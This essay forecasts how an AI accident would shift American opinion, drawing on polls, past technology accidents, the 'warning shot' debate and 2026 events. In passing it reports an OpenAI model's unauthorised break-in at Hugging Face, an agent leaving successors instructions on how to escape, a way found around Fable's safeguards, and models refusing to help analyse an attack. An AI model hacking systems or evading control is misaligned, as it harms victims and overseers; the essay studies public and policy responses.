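Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent disables the computers of a dozen American hospitals for two days. A few patients die, and the developer admits responsibility within a week. A suitable measure is the share of Americans who call AI's impact on society negative in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which was 39% in September 2026. The calculation is simple:

lasting shift = immediate shift × share that persists

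Past accidents can be used to estimate both the immediate shift in opinion and the share of it that persists. Opposition to new reactors rose 12 points after Three Mile Island, and half of that rise remained nine months later. Fear of self-driving cars rose 10 points after the death in Tempe, and 8 points of that remained early the next year. American support for more nuclear power fell about 8 points after Fukushima and had probably recovered within a year. The average immediate shift is 10 points, but 8 is a more cautious assumption for a hospital accident involving AI, because it would not be the first sign that AI can do harm. The shares that persisted were 50%, 80% and roughly zero, so one half is a reasonable central value.

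The forecast is a net rise of 8 × 0.5, or 4 points. The negative share would rise from 39% to 47% within weeks and fall to 43% after nine months.

The immediate shift could be anywhere from 3 to 15 points, and the share of it that persists could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Both are unlikely to be extreme at once, so the range combines each extreme with the other's central value (8 points or 50%). The lasting shift would then be between zero, if none of an 8-point shift persists, and 7.5 points, if half of a 15-point shift does. After nine months the negative share would be between 39% and about 47%.

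The forecast of the immediate shift would be wrong if most Americans had heard of the accident and the negative share rose by less than 3 points or more than 15. The forecast of how much of the shift would last would be wrong if the share was above 47% or below 39% nine months later. Pollsters would need to ask people whether they had heard of the accident, because otherwise anyone could excuse a failed forecast by saying that the news hadn't spread.

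Detecting a 4-point change is hard because the margin of error for a change between two Reuters/Ipsos polls is almost as large. Averaging three polls before the accident and three around the nine-month mark would reduce that margin from 3.8 points to 2.2. Opinion also changes without an accident. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose 8 points between 2025 and May 2026, twice the lasting effect forecast here. An analyst would therefore have to compare the later polls with the trend before the accident. Polling may also need to continue beyond nine months, since the decline in Dutch attitudes after Chernobyl came late.

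### Six famous cases are a poor sample

Most of the record comes from six technologies: IVF, nuclear power, GM food, vaccines, organ transplants and self-driving cars. Three of them (IVF, vaccines and transplants) won broad approval, though vaccines have since lost some of it. If the six were a random sample of new technologies, the true share that win broad approval could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% range by one standard method), which is hardly more useful than having no data.

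The past cases aren't a random sample, because historians and pollsters chose to study them after something dramatic happened. The AI Incident Database (2026), a catalogue of reported failures and misuses of AI, added 148 incidents (numbers 1471 to 1618) between May and July 2026. Hardly any of these became famous. A forecaster who learns only from famous accidents will overestimate how much a typical accident changes opinion.

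AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) has the same problem. It lists twelve events that activists used to argue for new policies, from Chernobyl to the Tuskegee study, and describes a policy result for ten. The exceptions are extreme weather, where the evidence is mixed, and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, which led to no significant change in policy. An event gets onto such a list because somebody used it successfully enough for others to remember. A list of every event activists tried to use would surely have a lower success rate.

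The list is more useful for showing that the size of the harm doesn't reliably predict the response. AI Impacts describes the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, while Covid-19 killed millions. It also says mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep contributed to Europe's opposition to GM food, though neither had much to do with GM food.

### The debate over warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic AI disagree about whether a smaller incident, which they call a *warning shot*, would lead to action. The term has no settled meaning. One definition that AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe, which would exclude Three Mile Island and every AI incident so far.

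Some people expect a real event to change minds about AI where arguments have failed. For years, many people dismissed warnings about AI as science fiction. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force policymakers to act. The day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, several people they interviewed thought that moment might have come. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said the break-in should be a "wake-up call" about loss of control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubted that the incident would bring regulation by itself, but thought that several such moments together could.

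Others reply that an incident changes minds only if people already know what kind of event would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens, and know what should follow. Without that preparation, they argue, people will blame the incident on a power cut or a careless company, and the next one will seem normal.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports halting the development of more powerful AI, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. It has to be likely, happen early enough, make a strong impression, be sudden and be unexpected. People have to see AI as the cause and turn against AI development as a result, and a policy has to be ready. The essay then checks possible disasters against most of these conditions. People probably wouldn't agree that AI had caused a pandemic engineered with it, since scientists still dispute where Covid-19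 came from. A pandemic might also make people want more AI, to develop vaccines faster. A cyberattack could have a similar effect, because AI also helps defenders.

The essay's best evidence is a comparison of two older attacks. In 2021, a ransom attack on the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led its operator to stop pumping fuel to the southeastern United States. Drivers rushed to petrol stations to panic-buy, though the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 hack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was technically harder, but few people outside the security profession remember it. People seem to notice disruption to their own lives more than the seriousness of an attack.

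Even a large disaster might not persuade committed sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics of AI risk considered warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to only 0.25%. However, the sceptics were predicting their own reactions to an imaginary event, and people may be bad at that.

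### Testing both sides on 2026

The Hugging Face break-in met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, and OpenAI admitted that its models had done it. Bills were already in Congress, and by mid-September Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). However, the break-in made a weak impression because nobody was hurt and no service that ordinary people used stopped.

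The polls give little support to the prediction that the break-ins would make the public pay more attention to AI. Quinnipiac's figures barely moved. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1% named the advancement of computers and technology in any month from April to September 2026. The question records only people's top concerns, so it would miss a rise from mild to moderate interest. But it is the best repeated measure of salience available, and the results make a large jump in salience after the break-ins very unlikely.

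Demand for regulation had little room to rise after OpenAI's disclosure. In a poll of 1,690 Americans published on 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, 89% already wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In Britain, YouGov asked in August who was most responsible for incidents like these, and 56% named the company that built the system, more than chose any other answer. In addition, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage. No known earlier poll asked the same questions, so the YouGov results don't show whether British opinion had changed.

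Officials reacted more than the public did. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, citing reports of earlier "red flags" inside the company. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that one of these concerned an agent that had left its successors instructions on how to escape. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation also became public that autumn. Yet by 16 September, eight weeks after the disclosure, Congress had almost no chance left of passing an AI law before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

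The most forceful federal action of the year came before the break-ins, and no accident prompted it. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that it alarmed national security officials. In June the president invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, but ruled out making this compulsory. Later that week the government put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its public version, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone until the controls ended two weeks later. A demonstration of what a model could do led an administration that disliked regulation to act, with no sign of public pressure.

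Those who stress interpretation were right that people would draw different lessons from the break-in, and Kahn and Forlini's article alone includes several. Hobbhahn saw a loss of control, while the security researcher Jake Williams suspected a failure in OpenAI's laboratory. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more open models without restrictions, because American models had refused to help his company analyse the attack. It used a Chinese model instead, and a policy researcher at Georgetown concluded that America needed competitive open models of its own.

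Many participants in the Engagious focus groups were horrified as soon as they heard the story, which is evidence against the claim that people need long preparation. So, at least for an incident this simple, getting people to pay attention is a bigger obstacle than getting them to understand.

Deaths don't guarantee attention to AI either. In May, Lior (2026) argued in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* that the law was barely responding, although these crimes were far worse than a break-in at a software company. A shooting has a human culprit, so people may see AI as only one of the tools. In the hospital accident, an agent would have acted alone. The accident would also test the theories better than the break-ins did, because everyone would hear of it.

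### How published forecasts have fared

In May 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year at 26%. To count, the law or order had to impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company, according to Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Five days after OpenAI's disclosure, 820 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 21% in a question with the same title. The two sites have different users, so this isn't clear evidence of a fall, but the break-in plainly hadn't convinced forecasters that a law was coming. By early December no known law or order had met the rule, and the June order had only invited companies to cooperate.

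One correct forecast is little evidence of whether 21% was the right number. It is more impressive than the forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, where the consensus in December 2025, with only 25 days left in the year, gave a 1% chance of a federal law regulating AI before the new year.

Forecasts of salience have been less accurate. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem a year later. The share was then about 0.4%. Their median forecast was 2%, but the result was 0.625%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. A few had predicted more than 5%, partly because they expected people to be losing jobs to AI. The same group underestimated AI sales, predicting that three leading AI companies would have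 annualised revenue of $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, one of the best forecasters in that group, predicted 2% again for December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more. Gallup's figures up to September are at the bottom of Cotra's likely range. Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points, based on a poll by the analyst David Shor. No known poll has repeated Shor's question. In October's ABC poll, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 15 points, but that question left almost no room for the undecided, who made up 24% of Shor's respondents.

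People who follow AI closely seem to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it, and their forecasts have been moving towards the polls. In 2025, the estimate for January 2028 in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) was 19.3%. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%. Even reaching 11.7% would require a more than tenfold rise in about a year and a half. It would put technology ahead of inflation (9%) and close to immigration (14%), according to figures one participant quoted.
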